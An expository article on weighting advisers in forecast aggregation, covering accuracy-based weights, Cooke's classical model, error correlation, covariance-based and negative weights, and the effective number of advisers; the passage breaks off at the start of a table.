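# Weighting Advisers by Past Accuracy and by the Overlap of Their Errors

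## Combining advice question after question

Forecast aggregation means combining the judgments of several advisers into one forecast or decision. The advisers may be people, statistical models or language models, and much of the literature calls them "experts" whether or not they are skilled. The aggregator is the person or program that combines their judgments. When the same advisers answer one question after another, the aggregator can learn from their records how much weight to give each adviser.

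A website might post one yes-or-no question a week, such as whether the central bank will raise its rate or whether a bill will pass by Friday. A few hundred people submit probabilities, and the operators want to publish a single number. Some of the forecasters have been right for years, while others have poor records. Many of them also read the same two newsletters. A plain average ignores the forecasters' records and counts each newsletter's view once for every forecaster who reads it.

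### The protocol

The website goes through the same steps every week.

1. Each adviser sends in a forecast.
2. The aggregator multiplies each forecast by that adviser's weight, adds up the results and publishes the sum.
3. The event happens or fails to happen.
4. The aggregator and every adviser incur a loss, the penalty for having been wrong.
5. The aggregator changes the weights for the following week, as a rule in favour of those who did well.

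*Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for the French weather service, which has used a version of it for several years to forecast temperature. The advisers are weather models, and the aggregator uses only their predictions and the observed temperatures.

A weight is a number that determines how much an adviser's input counts. Suppose Ana says 90%, and Ben and Carl, who share a newsletter, both say 60%. With equal weights of one third, the combined forecast is 70%. If Ana gets a weight of one half because of her better record, and Ben and Carl get a quarter each, it is 75%. Most methods use weights that are zero or above and sum to one, so the combined forecast stays within the range of the individual forecasts.

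Computer scientists call this kind of problem "online", a term taken from online algorithms, which must make decisions before all their inputs have arrived (Hartline, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026). The word here means sequential and does not refer to the internet. An offline method would fit the weights once to old data and then keep them fixed.

### Losses, errors and feedback

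The usual loss for probability forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happens, the loss is 0.01 for Ana's 90% forecast, 0.16 each for Ben's and Carl's forecasts, and 0.09 for the equal average of 70%. The Brier score is the mean of these squared differences over many questions. Lower scores are better, and an adviser who always says 50% scores 0.25.

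An error, unlike a loss, has a sign. In the week just described, Ana's error was −0.1, and Ben and Carl both erred by −0.4. Error correlation measures how far two advisers tend to err on the same questions and in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two readers of the same newsletter might have an error correlation of 0.9. The error covariance matrix has each adviser's error variance on the diagonal and each pair's error covariance off it. Suppose that over many weeks all three advisers have an error variance of 0.20 and their errors average zero, so each adviser's expected Brier score is also 0.20. If Ben and Carl's error correlation is 0.9, their covariance is 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. Ana's covariance with each of them is lower, say 0.12.

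| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Carl | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark. The benchmark is usually the adviser who turns out to have done best, whom nobody could have picked out in advance. If the website loses 9.5 over fifty weeks and the best forecaster loses 8.5, the regret is 1.0, or 0.02 a week. Regret is negative when the aggregator beats the benchmark.

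How fast an aggregator can learn any of this depends on what feedback it sees. On the website, one outcome is enough to score all three hundred forecasts. This is called full feedback, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the case easy in one respect, since there is no need to explore. A doctor who hears conflicting advice about three treatments learns less, because the patient receives only one and the effects of the other two remain unknown. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, which pays out only on the lever the gambler pulls. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a protocol of this kind, in which each adviser estimates the value of every option, the aggregator picks one option, and only that option's reward is revealed.

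### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Averaging works because errors partly cancel. When Ana's estimate is too high and Ben's is too low, their average is closer to the truth than at least one of the estimates, and often closer than both. How much cancels depends on how much the errors overlap, and is easy to derive for an equally weighted average.

Let N advisers each have error variance a, and let every pair have covariance c. The error of the average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix, of which N are variances and N(N − 1) are covariances. Dividing the sum by N multiplies its variance by 1/N², so:

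variance of the average's error = [N·a + N(N − 1)·c] / N² = c + (a − c)/N

Only the second term shrinks as advisers join. With a = 0.20 and c = 0.12, the variance is 0.16 with two advisers, 0.14 with four, 0.128 with ten and about 0.121 with a hundred. It can't fall below 0.12, however many advisers join. For any values of a and c with c below a, ten advisers achieve nine tenths of the largest reduction in variance possible through averaging.

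The table of three shows the same effect with unequal overlaps. Its nine entries sum to 1.44, and dividing by nine gives an error variance of 0.16 for the equal average. The average of Ana and Ben alone has the same variance, so including Carl with equal weight doesn't help, even though his record is as good as theirs. An aggregator that knows the matrix can do somewhat better by giving the three unequal weights.

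Part of c comes from uncertainty that no adviser could remove. If the question is whether a fair coin will land heads, every sensible adviser says 50%, and they are all wrong by 0.5 in the same direction. Both a and c are then 0.25, so combining any number of these advisers is no more accurate than asking one.

The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero. If everyone leans the same way, the square of that shared bias must be added to the formula's result, and it does not shrink with N either. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked 139 students to guess the number of pages in a book. It had 784, and the average guess was 561. In a second experiment, 105 students guessed the number of candies in a jar that held 636, and their average was 531. They then drew random groups of different sizes from the candy guesses.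 Groups of five had the best chance of landing within 5% of the truth, at about 14%. For larger groups the chance fell towards zero, because their averages cluster more tightly around the same wrong number.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared 8,650 sets of forecasts from a long-running survey of American economists with simulated forecasts that disagreed just as much but had independent, unbiased errors. The average of the simulated forecasts beat most members of its group in 99.8% of cases and every member in 16.3%. For the real economists, the figures were 66.8% and 1.7%. The comparison shows that a large part of the economists' error was shared, so averaging did not remove it. It cannot distinguish a common bias from correlated errors, because the two look the same on any one question.

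### The crowd-error identity

A second piece of algebra often appears in arguments for diverse groups. For any set of forecasts on one question,

crowd error = average individual error − spread of the estimates

where the crowd error is the squared error of the equal average, and the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from that average. In the week when Ana said 90% and the others 60%, the individual losses of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16 average 0.11. The spread is 0.02. The difference is 0.09, which is indeed the loss of the 70% forecast. The result goes by the name of the diversity prediction theorem, after the social scientist Scott Page, and it needs no assumption about independence or skill. The same identity holds for unequal weights if both averages on the right use them.

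Since the spread is never negative, the crowd can never do worse than its members do on average. But adding diversity does not necessarily make a group more accurate. Reia and Fontanari, as well as Nobre and Fontanari, point out that the spread and the average individual error cannot vary independently, because changing the spread means changing the forecasts, which also changes the individual errors.

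For example, if Carl changes his estimate from 60% to 0%, the spread rises from 0.02 to 0.14 and the crowd error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. If he changes it to 100% instead, the spread rises to about 0.03, but the crowd error falls to about 0.03. The identity holds in both cases, but it only describes the result of his change and can't be used to predict it.

The data do not support the stronger claim. In the economists' forecasts of nominal GDP, Reia and Fontanari found that more spread went with a larger crowd error, with rank correlations of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. This is not evidence that disagreement does harm, because their simulated forecasters showed the same pattern more strongly. Hard questions probably produce both disagreement and error. Nobre and Fontanari held the question fixed by comparing random groups drawn from the same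 candy guesses, and found a correlation close to zero. But those groups differed in spread only by chance, so comparing them is a poor test of recruiting people who think differently.

The variance formula supports a conditional case for diversity. If the advisers' individual accuracy a stays the same and their covariance c falls, the error of the average can be expected to fall. The identity agrees with this on average over many questions, since the expected spread is (a − c)(1 − 1/N), and subtracting it from a gives c + (a − c)/N. This conclusion depends on holding a fixed, and Pfitzner and colleagues include that condition when they use the identity to recommend uncorrelated models "with similar accuracy". It also helps to distinguish diversity as spread from diversity as low error correlation, as Douven does in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). Spread can be measured as soon as the forecasts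 arrive, while measuring error correlation requires a record of outcomes over many questions.

### Two benchmarks

An aggregator that learns has to be compared with a benchmark, because a low total loss may only mean that the questions were easy. Most of the theory uses one of two benchmarks, both known only in hindsight. One is the best single adviser, whose forecasts had the lowest total loss over the whole period. The other is the best weighted combination, the fixed set of weights that would have given the lowest total loss over the same period.

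The best combination is always at least as accurate as the best single adviser, because putting all the weight on one person is itself a combination. It can also be much more accurate. Suppose that one pundit says 90% every week, another says 10% every week, and the event happens half the time. Each has a Brier score of 0.41, but their average is always 50%, which scores 0.25. For two equally accurate advisers with unbiased errors, averaging their advice equally reduces the mean squared error by (a − c)/2, where a is the mean squared error of each adviser and c is the mean product of their errors. The reduction is large when their errors are unrelated or opposed, and zero when they always give the same advice.

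The pundits also show what is wrong with the easier benchmark. An aggregator that copied either of them for a year would have zero regret against the best single adviser, yet score far worse than someone who had never read the question. Abels and colleagues make the general point that when every adviser is poor, low regret against the best of them is little evidence of good decisions. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) argues similarly that a decision-maker who can see all the forecasts should be held to a stricter benchmark than the best single forecaster. That benchmark is harder to match, so the guarantees on regret are weaker.

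In weather forecasting the difference is large enough to matter. Pfitzner and colleagues combined eleven temperature forecasts at 33 French stations. The equal average had a typical (root mean squared) error of 1.41°C, compared with 1.37°C for the best single forecast, chosen afterwards for each station and forecasting range, and 1.23°C for the best fixed combination. Their best learned weights reached 1.26°C without hindsight, so their regret against the best single forecast was negative.

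This is partly because an adviser can be bad on average and still be useful. Five of the eleven forecasts were quantiles, and all but the middle one were deliberately low or high. For ten days one December in the Alpine town of Chamonix, only the two lowest quantiles stayed close to the measured temperature, while every other forecast was too warm. A combination can use these two quantiles even though they would never be chosen as the best single adviser. In this case, however, the quantiles improved the overall score only slightly.

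Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, found a similar ordering with five forecasting systems over India. Their measure extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature, and lower is again better. Equal weighting scored 0.699, made worse by three systems that scored above 1. The best single system scored 0.583, and a mixture that learned as it went along scored 0.515.

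Both benchmarks need adjusting when advisers skip questions, as people on a website do. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, faced this problem with forecasts of electricity demand, where one adviser may specialise in winter and another in public holidays. They compare the aggregator with a single adviser only over the periods that adviser forecast. For a fixed combination, they rescale the weights of the advisers who are present to sum to one, and they count a period less when more of the combination's original weight belongs to absent advisers.

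## Turning a known accuracy into a weight

Suppose that the aggregator knows how accurate each adviser is and that the advisers' errors are independent. Neither assumption holds on a real website, but together they give exact formulas for the weights, and methods for cases where the assumptions fail usually start from those formulas.

### Votes

Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and let p be an adviser's chance of voting for the right one. If the truth is yes, the adviser votes yes with probability p. If the truth is no, the adviser votes yes with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same factor. Because the errors are independent, the factors of different advisers multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each adviser has the weight

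w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and the side with the larger total wins. The weight is the log-odds of the adviser being right. For every possible pattern of votes this rule picks the more probable answer, so no other rule can be right more often. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the result as a theorem and point for its proof to a 1979 work by Shapley and a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

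Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and three others 70% of the time. The weights are ln 9 = 2.20 for the first and ln(7/3) = 0.85 for each of the others. If all three disagree with the strong adviser, they win by 2.54 to 2.20. The difference of 0.34 corresponds to odds of 1.41 to 1, so the three are right in about 59% of such cases. Two of them could not outvote the strong adviser. Over all questions, the weighted vote is right 91.0% of the time, against 90% for the strong adviser alone and 84.7% for a majority vote with ties broken by a coin.

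The gain can be larger, as in Shapley and Grofman's example of two advisers who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The best adviser alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two strong advisers decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't.

An adviser's weight depends only on that adviser's accuracy, whoever else is in the group, but an adviser's influence does depend on the others. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third adviser outweighs the other two together and decides every question. If the first improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, although the other two weights have not moved. (The weights printed in Shapley and Grofman's examples are base-10 logarithms with a base-e label. The base rescales all the weights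 equally, so it makes no difference to any decision.)

Many sets of weights also lead to the same decisions. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) reports that there are only seven distinct weighted majority rules for five advisers. Small mistakes in p therefore often leave the decisions unchanged, though a short record can produce large mistakes.

At p = 0.5 the weight is ln 1 = 0, so the aggregator ignores the vote. Below 0.5 the weight is negative. Someone who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so their yes counts as much as a no from someone who is right 70% of the time. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an extreme case, with two advisers at 0.8 and a third who is always wrong. When all three agree, their answer is certainly wrong. An aggregator who knew this would ignore the first two and do the opposite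 of what the third advised.

Some advisers are reliably wrong. Abramowitz and colleagues mention spacecraft sensors that have drifted far out of calibration, but they would like to believe that jurors and peer reviewers are not that bad. They suggest rounding negative weights up to zero where such weights seem inappropriate.

### What the voting formula assumes

If the prior odds are not equal and yes has a prior probability π, the aggregator adds ln(π/(1 − π)) to the yes side and leaves the advisers' weights unchanged. Suppose a bill has a 20% chance of passing before the advisers give their opinions, which adds −1.39. The three advisers at 0.7 say it will pass and the one at 0.9 says it won't. The three still narrowly outweigh the one, but the prior brings the probability of passage down to 26%.

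The formula also assumes that a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad. If a wrong yes is twice as bad, the total weight for yes must exceed the total for no by more than ln 2 = 0.69. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group that requires a special majority to amend its constitution because it is reluctant to change it. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out how such biases and the advisers' competences determine whether the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted or qualified majority, or deference to a single expert.

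A less obvious assumption is that p is the same whichever answer is true. An adviser might recognise 90% of the bills that will pass but only 60% of those that will fail. This adviser needs two weights, ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 for a yes and ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for a no.

The formula requires advisers to be independent given the truth, meaning that once the answer is fixed, one adviser's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. Two advisers who read the same newsletter break this condition, and the formula then gives them too much combined weight.

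### Numerical estimates

For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the usual aim is the smallest expected squared error. Let adviser i's error average zero and have variance vᵢ, and let the weights wᵢ sum to one. With independent errors, the combined estimate has error variance

Σ wᵢ² vᵢ

Moving a small weight ε from adviser j to adviser i changes the error variance by about 2ε(wᵢvᵢ − wⱼvⱼ). At the minimum, no such move can reduce it, so wᵢvᵢ must be equal for all advisers. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/vᵢ, and the resulting error variance is 1/Σ(1/vᵢ).

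If three advisers have typical errors of 1°C, 2°C and 2°C, their variances are 1, 4 and 4. Equal weighting gives an error variance of 1.0, no better than using the first adviser alone. Inverse-variance weights of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth reduce it to 0.67. Halving an adviser's typical error quadruples the weight, and even a very poor adviser keeps a small positive one. The aggregator has to subtract any known bias first. After that correction, an adviser who always reads three degrees low is as useful as one who always reads correctly.

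The formula needs variances that settle as the record grows, but some may never settle. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined about 10,000 forecasts by 698 scientific and technical experts. The running average of their errors, measured relative to the true values, never converged because ever larger errors kept occurring. An inverse-variance weight estimated from such data mostly reflects an adviser's largest error so far. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates at all and should ask them for probability distributions instead.

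### Probabilities

An aggregator can average probabilities directly, or average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose two equally weighted advisers say 99% and 50%. The average of their probabilities is 74.5%. Their log-odds are 4.60 and 0, and the mean of 2.30 converts to 90.9%. Averaging log-odds gives near-certain forecasts far more influence, and one adviser who says 0% or 100% determines the result regardless of the other forecasts.

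This matters most when the confident adviser is wrong. If the event does not happen, the log-odds average has a squared loss of 0.83, which is worse than the two advisers' mean loss of 0.62. The plain average has a loss of 0.56, and by the crowd-error identity it can never do worse than the advisers' mean loss. If the event does happen, the log-odds average loses only 0.01, against 0.07 for the plain average.

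The main argument for averaging log-odds is that averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes this partly to the limits of the probability scale. A forecaster who ought to say 97% has little room to err upwards and plenty to err downwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Averaging log-odds arguably avoids this. The second reason applies to both methods. Each forecaster allows for not having seen the others' evidence, and so stays closer to 50% than the group should.

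If three advisers start from even odds, see separate evidence and all say 70%, averaging either their probabilities or their log-odds gives 70%. But Bayes' rule multiplies the three odds of 7 to 3, giving 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The log-odds should be added in this case, with a weight of one each. This is the voting formula again, since a yes from an adviser who is right 70% of the time amounts to a forecast of 70%. If all three had seen the same evidence, 70% would have been the right answer, so how far to push a forecast away from 50% depends on how much the advisers' information overlaps.

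A similar choice arises when advisers give ranges for a quantity. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert who is 90% sure the answer lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two distributions keeps both original ranges plausible. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of 33 expert panels, a standard test at the 5% level rejected the ranges made by averaging end points.

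### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, is widely used to weight experts who give distributions. Engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies use it for quantities that nobody can measure in time for a decision. By 2025 Cooke had data from 107 panels, averaging 11 experts each. The formulas below follow Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

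1. **Seed questions.** Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest, and also for some ten to fifteen seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst has or will soon get. One panel had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.
2. **Calibration score.** The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these probabilities pᵢ, and let sᵢ be the share of the N true values that fell in interval i. The analyst computes 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) and compares it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the resulting p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large.
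3. **Information score.** This measures how narrow the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over a range that covers every expert's answers and a margin on either side. For each question it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is interval i's share of that range, and the score is the average over the questions. Some quantities call for a logarithmic scale instead.
4. **Cut-off and weight.** An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. Everyone else gets calibration × information, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.
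5. **Combination.** The analyst averages the experts' distributions with these weights, tries different cut-offs, and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the highest calibration × information on the seed questions.

The calibration score varies far more than the information score. If ten true values fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 across an expert's intervals, the statistic is 2.1 and the calibration score is 0.55. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across an overconfident colleague's intervals, six of the ten lie outside the 90% ranges, the statistic is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018. Even with twice the information score, the colleague would get less than 1% of the combined weight before any cut-off. Poorly calibrated experts are common. Of the 530 experts in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed, only 140 would pass a conventional calibration test at the 5% level.

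These weights use a cut-off and a product partly so that, in the long run, an expert gets the highest expected score by answering honestly. They don't follow from Bayes' rule or from minimising error. Cooke considered choosing the weights that gave the best combined score on the seed questions, but found that those often bore little relation to how well the individual experts had done. The weights he adopted also don't adjust for shared errors, although Kallen and Cooke (2002) could reject independence in about half of the panels they tested in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*.

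### Its record against equal weighting

The classical model beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when both were scored on the seed questions. This is weak evidence for the model, because the same questions were used to set its weights. The quantities of interest seldom become known, so a fairer test is to withhold some seed questions, compute the weights from the rest and score both methods on the withheld ones.

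When Colson and Cooke withheld a fifth of the questions, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights doing better in at least 42 would be about 2 in 10 million.

Performance weighting won because its distributions were narrower. On the withheld questions, the mean calibration score was 0.54 for equal weighting and 0.43 for performance weighting. Neither figure is bad, since a perfectly calibrated source averages 0.5, but they give a user who cares only about calibration no reason to prefer performance weights. The contest also used the model's own measure, calibration × information. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane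 and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of calibration to the same 49 studies, and four favoured performance weights. However, changing the measure is a different test from changing the questions, so this result does not cancel performance weighting's lower calibration score on the withheld questions.

The main dispute is over how to withhold questions when testing the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) removed one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights set on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) split the questions of 13 larger studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical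 model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) returned to removing single questions. They found no clear advantage over equal weighting and doubted whether seed questions were worth the resources they required.

Cooke's objection is that removing one question tilts the weights against the answer to that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Both fit the data equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert fits the remaining data four times as well as the second, and the combined probability of the missing tail drops to 0.32. Removing a head has the reverse effect. When each of ten tosses is predicted this way, the probability assigned to the full set of results is about a hundredth of what equal weights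 would give.

The bias is real, but the example also shows that the weights are unstable, since a single toss can move the combination from 0.5 to 0.68. If ten new tosses split evenly between heads and tails, a combination fixed at 0.68 would assign the results only half the probability that the original combination did. Removing single questions exaggerates the harm from this instability, but there is some harm. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights on 560 different subsets of the seed questions. Only eight of the 20 experts received weight on any subset, and for seven of those eight the weight varied between zero and one.

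Withholding a fifth also has a drawback, since with ten seed questions only two remain for scoring. The exact fraction seems to make only a modest difference. Performance weights won 22 to 26 of the 33 studies when at least half of the questions were used to set them, and 19 to 22 when fewer were.

The advantage depends heavily on having at least one good expert on the panel. Across the 49 studies, the ratio of the two methods' scores on withheld questions averaged 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 elsewhere. To test whether differences in skill were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, a thousand times per study. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled ones, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But experts can differ in skill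 while weights based on ten questions may still be too noisy to exploit the difference, so Cooke and colleagues go too far in taking this result as evidence against equal weighting itself.

For a single best guess, weighting experts by performance helps less than combining their distributions instead of averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues found that, compared with averaging the experts' medians, using the median of the equally weighted distribution reduced the typical error on the seed questions by about 32%, and using the median of the performance-weighted distribution reduced it by about 39%.

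## Discounting advisers whose errors overlap

Log-odds weights, inverse-variance weights and Cooke's performance weights all depend only on each adviser's own record, so two advisers who always make the same mistakes get twice the combined weight that one of them would get alone. Someone combining the advice can correct for this if they also know how the errors overlap. The correction sometimes gives the least accurate adviser the largest weight, and it can make a weight negative.

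### The best weights for a known covariance matrix

Let C be the error covariance matrix, with entry Cᵢⱼ for advisers i and j. Assume that the aggregator knows C, that every adviser's errors average zero, and that the weights sum to one. The combined forecast then has error variance

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The argument for independent advisers needs only a small change. Let kᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ wⱼ, which is the covariance between adviser i's error and the error of the combined forecast. Moving a small weight ε from adviser j to adviser i changes the error variance by about 2ε(kᵢ − kⱼ), so at the minimum every adviser must have the same k. In matrix form, C·w = k·**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives w = k·C⁻¹·**1**. Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones adds up each row, and the weights must sum to one, so

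wᵢ = (sum of row i of C⁻¹) / (sum of all the entries of C⁻¹)

The error variance is Σ wᵢkᵢ, which equals k, and k is 1 divided by the sum of all the entries of C⁻¹. If the errors are independent, C⁻¹ has 1/vᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives the inverse-variance weights again.

Bates and Granger (1969) worked out how to combine two forecasts and tested the method on forecasts of airline passenger numbers, where the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit Newbold and Granger with extending the method to larger groups of forecasts in 1974. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, used a Bayesian approach and found that the same weighted average is the mean of the aggregator's updated distribution if the errors follow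 a joint normal distribution and the aggregator has no prior opinion about the quantity. He also found that the result is quite sensitive to how dependent the errors are on one another.

### When the least accurate adviser counts most

Suppose Dana and Eli forecast temperature from the same weather model. Each has an error variance of 1, and their error correlation is 0.8. Faye uses a method of her own, and her errors are independent of theirs but have a variance of 1.5. The inverse of their covariance matrix is:

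| | Dana | Eli | Faye | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2.778 | −2.222 | 0 | 0.556 |
| Eli | −2.222 | 2.778 | 0 | 0.556 |
| Faye | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The row sums total 1.778. Dividing each row sum by that total gives Dana and Eli a weight of 0.3125 each and Faye 0.375. The error variance is 1/1.778 = 0.5625. As a check, Dana's k is 0.3125 + 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.5625, and Faye's is 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.5625.

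| Weighting | Dana | Eli | Faye | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (inverse variance) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.600 |
| Equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 |
| Best | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

Faye is the least accurate of the three but gets the largest weight. Weighting by accuracy alone does worse than a simple average because it puts three quarters of the weight on the other two, whose average has a variance of 0.9, hardly better than either alone.

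The ranking of the rules depends on the correlation r between Dana's and Eli's errors. Dana's and Eli's row sums are each 1/(1 + r), and Faye's stays at 1/1.5. At r = 0.5 all three row sums are equal, so equal weighting is exactly right. At higher r, Faye gets the most weight. Accuracy-only weights beat equal weights only if r is below about 0.24, and the errors of two people who use the same weather model could easily be more correlated than that.

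Even at r = 0.8, though, the best weights reduce the error variance by less than 1% compared with equal weights. Errors in estimating C from a short record can easily increase it by more than that.

### Negative weights

With two advisers, the formula gives the first one the weight

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. Suppose Gina has an error variance of 1, Hugo has 4, and their correlation is 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. Gina's weight is (4 − 1.6)/1.8 = 1.33, and Hugo's is (1 − 1.6)/1.8 = −0.33. The combined error variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for Gina alone.

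If Gina forecasts 20°C and Hugo 23°C, the combined forecast is 19°C, which is lower than either of theirs. The same things mislead both forecasters, but they mislead Hugo more. When Gina is one degree too high, Hugo is on average 1.6 degrees too high. A Hugo forecast far above Gina's is therefore evidence that Gina is too high as well, and the best correction is to lower her forecast by a third of the gap between them.

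Hugo's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.5. At exactly 0.5 his weight is zero, and the combination is no better than Gina alone. If his errors were independent of hers, his weight would be 0.2 and the error variance would be 0.8, the same as at a correlation of 0.8. In theory, a strongly correlated adviser can therefore be as useful as an independent one if the aggregator knows the correlation.

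Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain that negative weights appear when forecasts have a high positive correlation. This typically means that the forecasts overshoot or undershoot together, and a combination with a negative weight can fall outside their range. They also describe a case in which a negative weight would be a mistake. If Hugo repeated Gina's forecast with random slips added, the gap between their forecasts would contain no information about Gina's error, and his best weight would be zero. A negative weight is sound when the weaker adviser exaggerates the stronger one's errors and a long, stable record shows it.

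Without such a record, the negative weight is risky. Suppose the aggregator uses weights of 1.33 and −0.33, but the true correlation is 0.5. The error variance is then 1.33 instead of 0.8, a third higher than if the aggregator had ignored Hugo. These weights increase the error variance, compared with ignoring Hugo, whenever the true correlation is below about 0.69.

The problem is worse when the advisers are almost equally good. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.05 and a correlation of 0.98, the weights are 1.65 and −0.65. A few unusual weeks could reverse the estimates of the two standard deviations, and the weights would then swap. With a correlation of exactly 1 and equal variances, C has no inverse. The two advisers then make identical errors, so only the sum of their weights matters.

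*Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) shows how badly discounting for overlapping errors can go with real data. The forecasts came from four large econometric models and covered growth in American real and nominal output, one to four quarters ahead, between 1971 and 1982. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. For one quarter, the four models predicted growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%. Weights based on the five preceding observations ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%.

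With twenty observations, the results were less absurd, but the covariance weights still had a higher mean squared error than the simple average in seven of the eight series. Using the simple average instead cut the mean squared error by an average of 17.6%, and treating the errors as independent cut it by 17.4%. Forcing the combined forecast to stay within the range of the four models' forecasts cut it by only 6.9%. The independence assumption was plainly false here, but it did well because the four models were about equally accurate, so it produced nearly equal weights instead of extreme ones.

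A common remedy is to forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) uses a result by Jagannathan and Ma to explain why this can help. The constrained weights are the ones the ordinary formula would give for a matrix with smaller covariances. In the example, the constraint gives Gina a weight of 1 and Hugo 0. The formula would give the same weights if their covariance were 1.0 instead of 1.6 and Hugo's variance were 2.8 instead of 4. The constraint therefore has the same effect as lowering a suspiciously high estimate of the overlap.

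Radchenko and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary lower limit on an adviser's weight, and they treat the limit as another quantity to tune. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method could improve on equal weighting by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment.

### The effective number of advisers

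Suppose n advisers all have error variance v and every pair has correlation r. By the variance formula for an equal average, their average has error variance

v·[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent advisers with the same variance v would have error variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of advisers:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

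| Error correlation r | 2 advisers | 10 advisers | 100 advisers | Ceiling 1/r |
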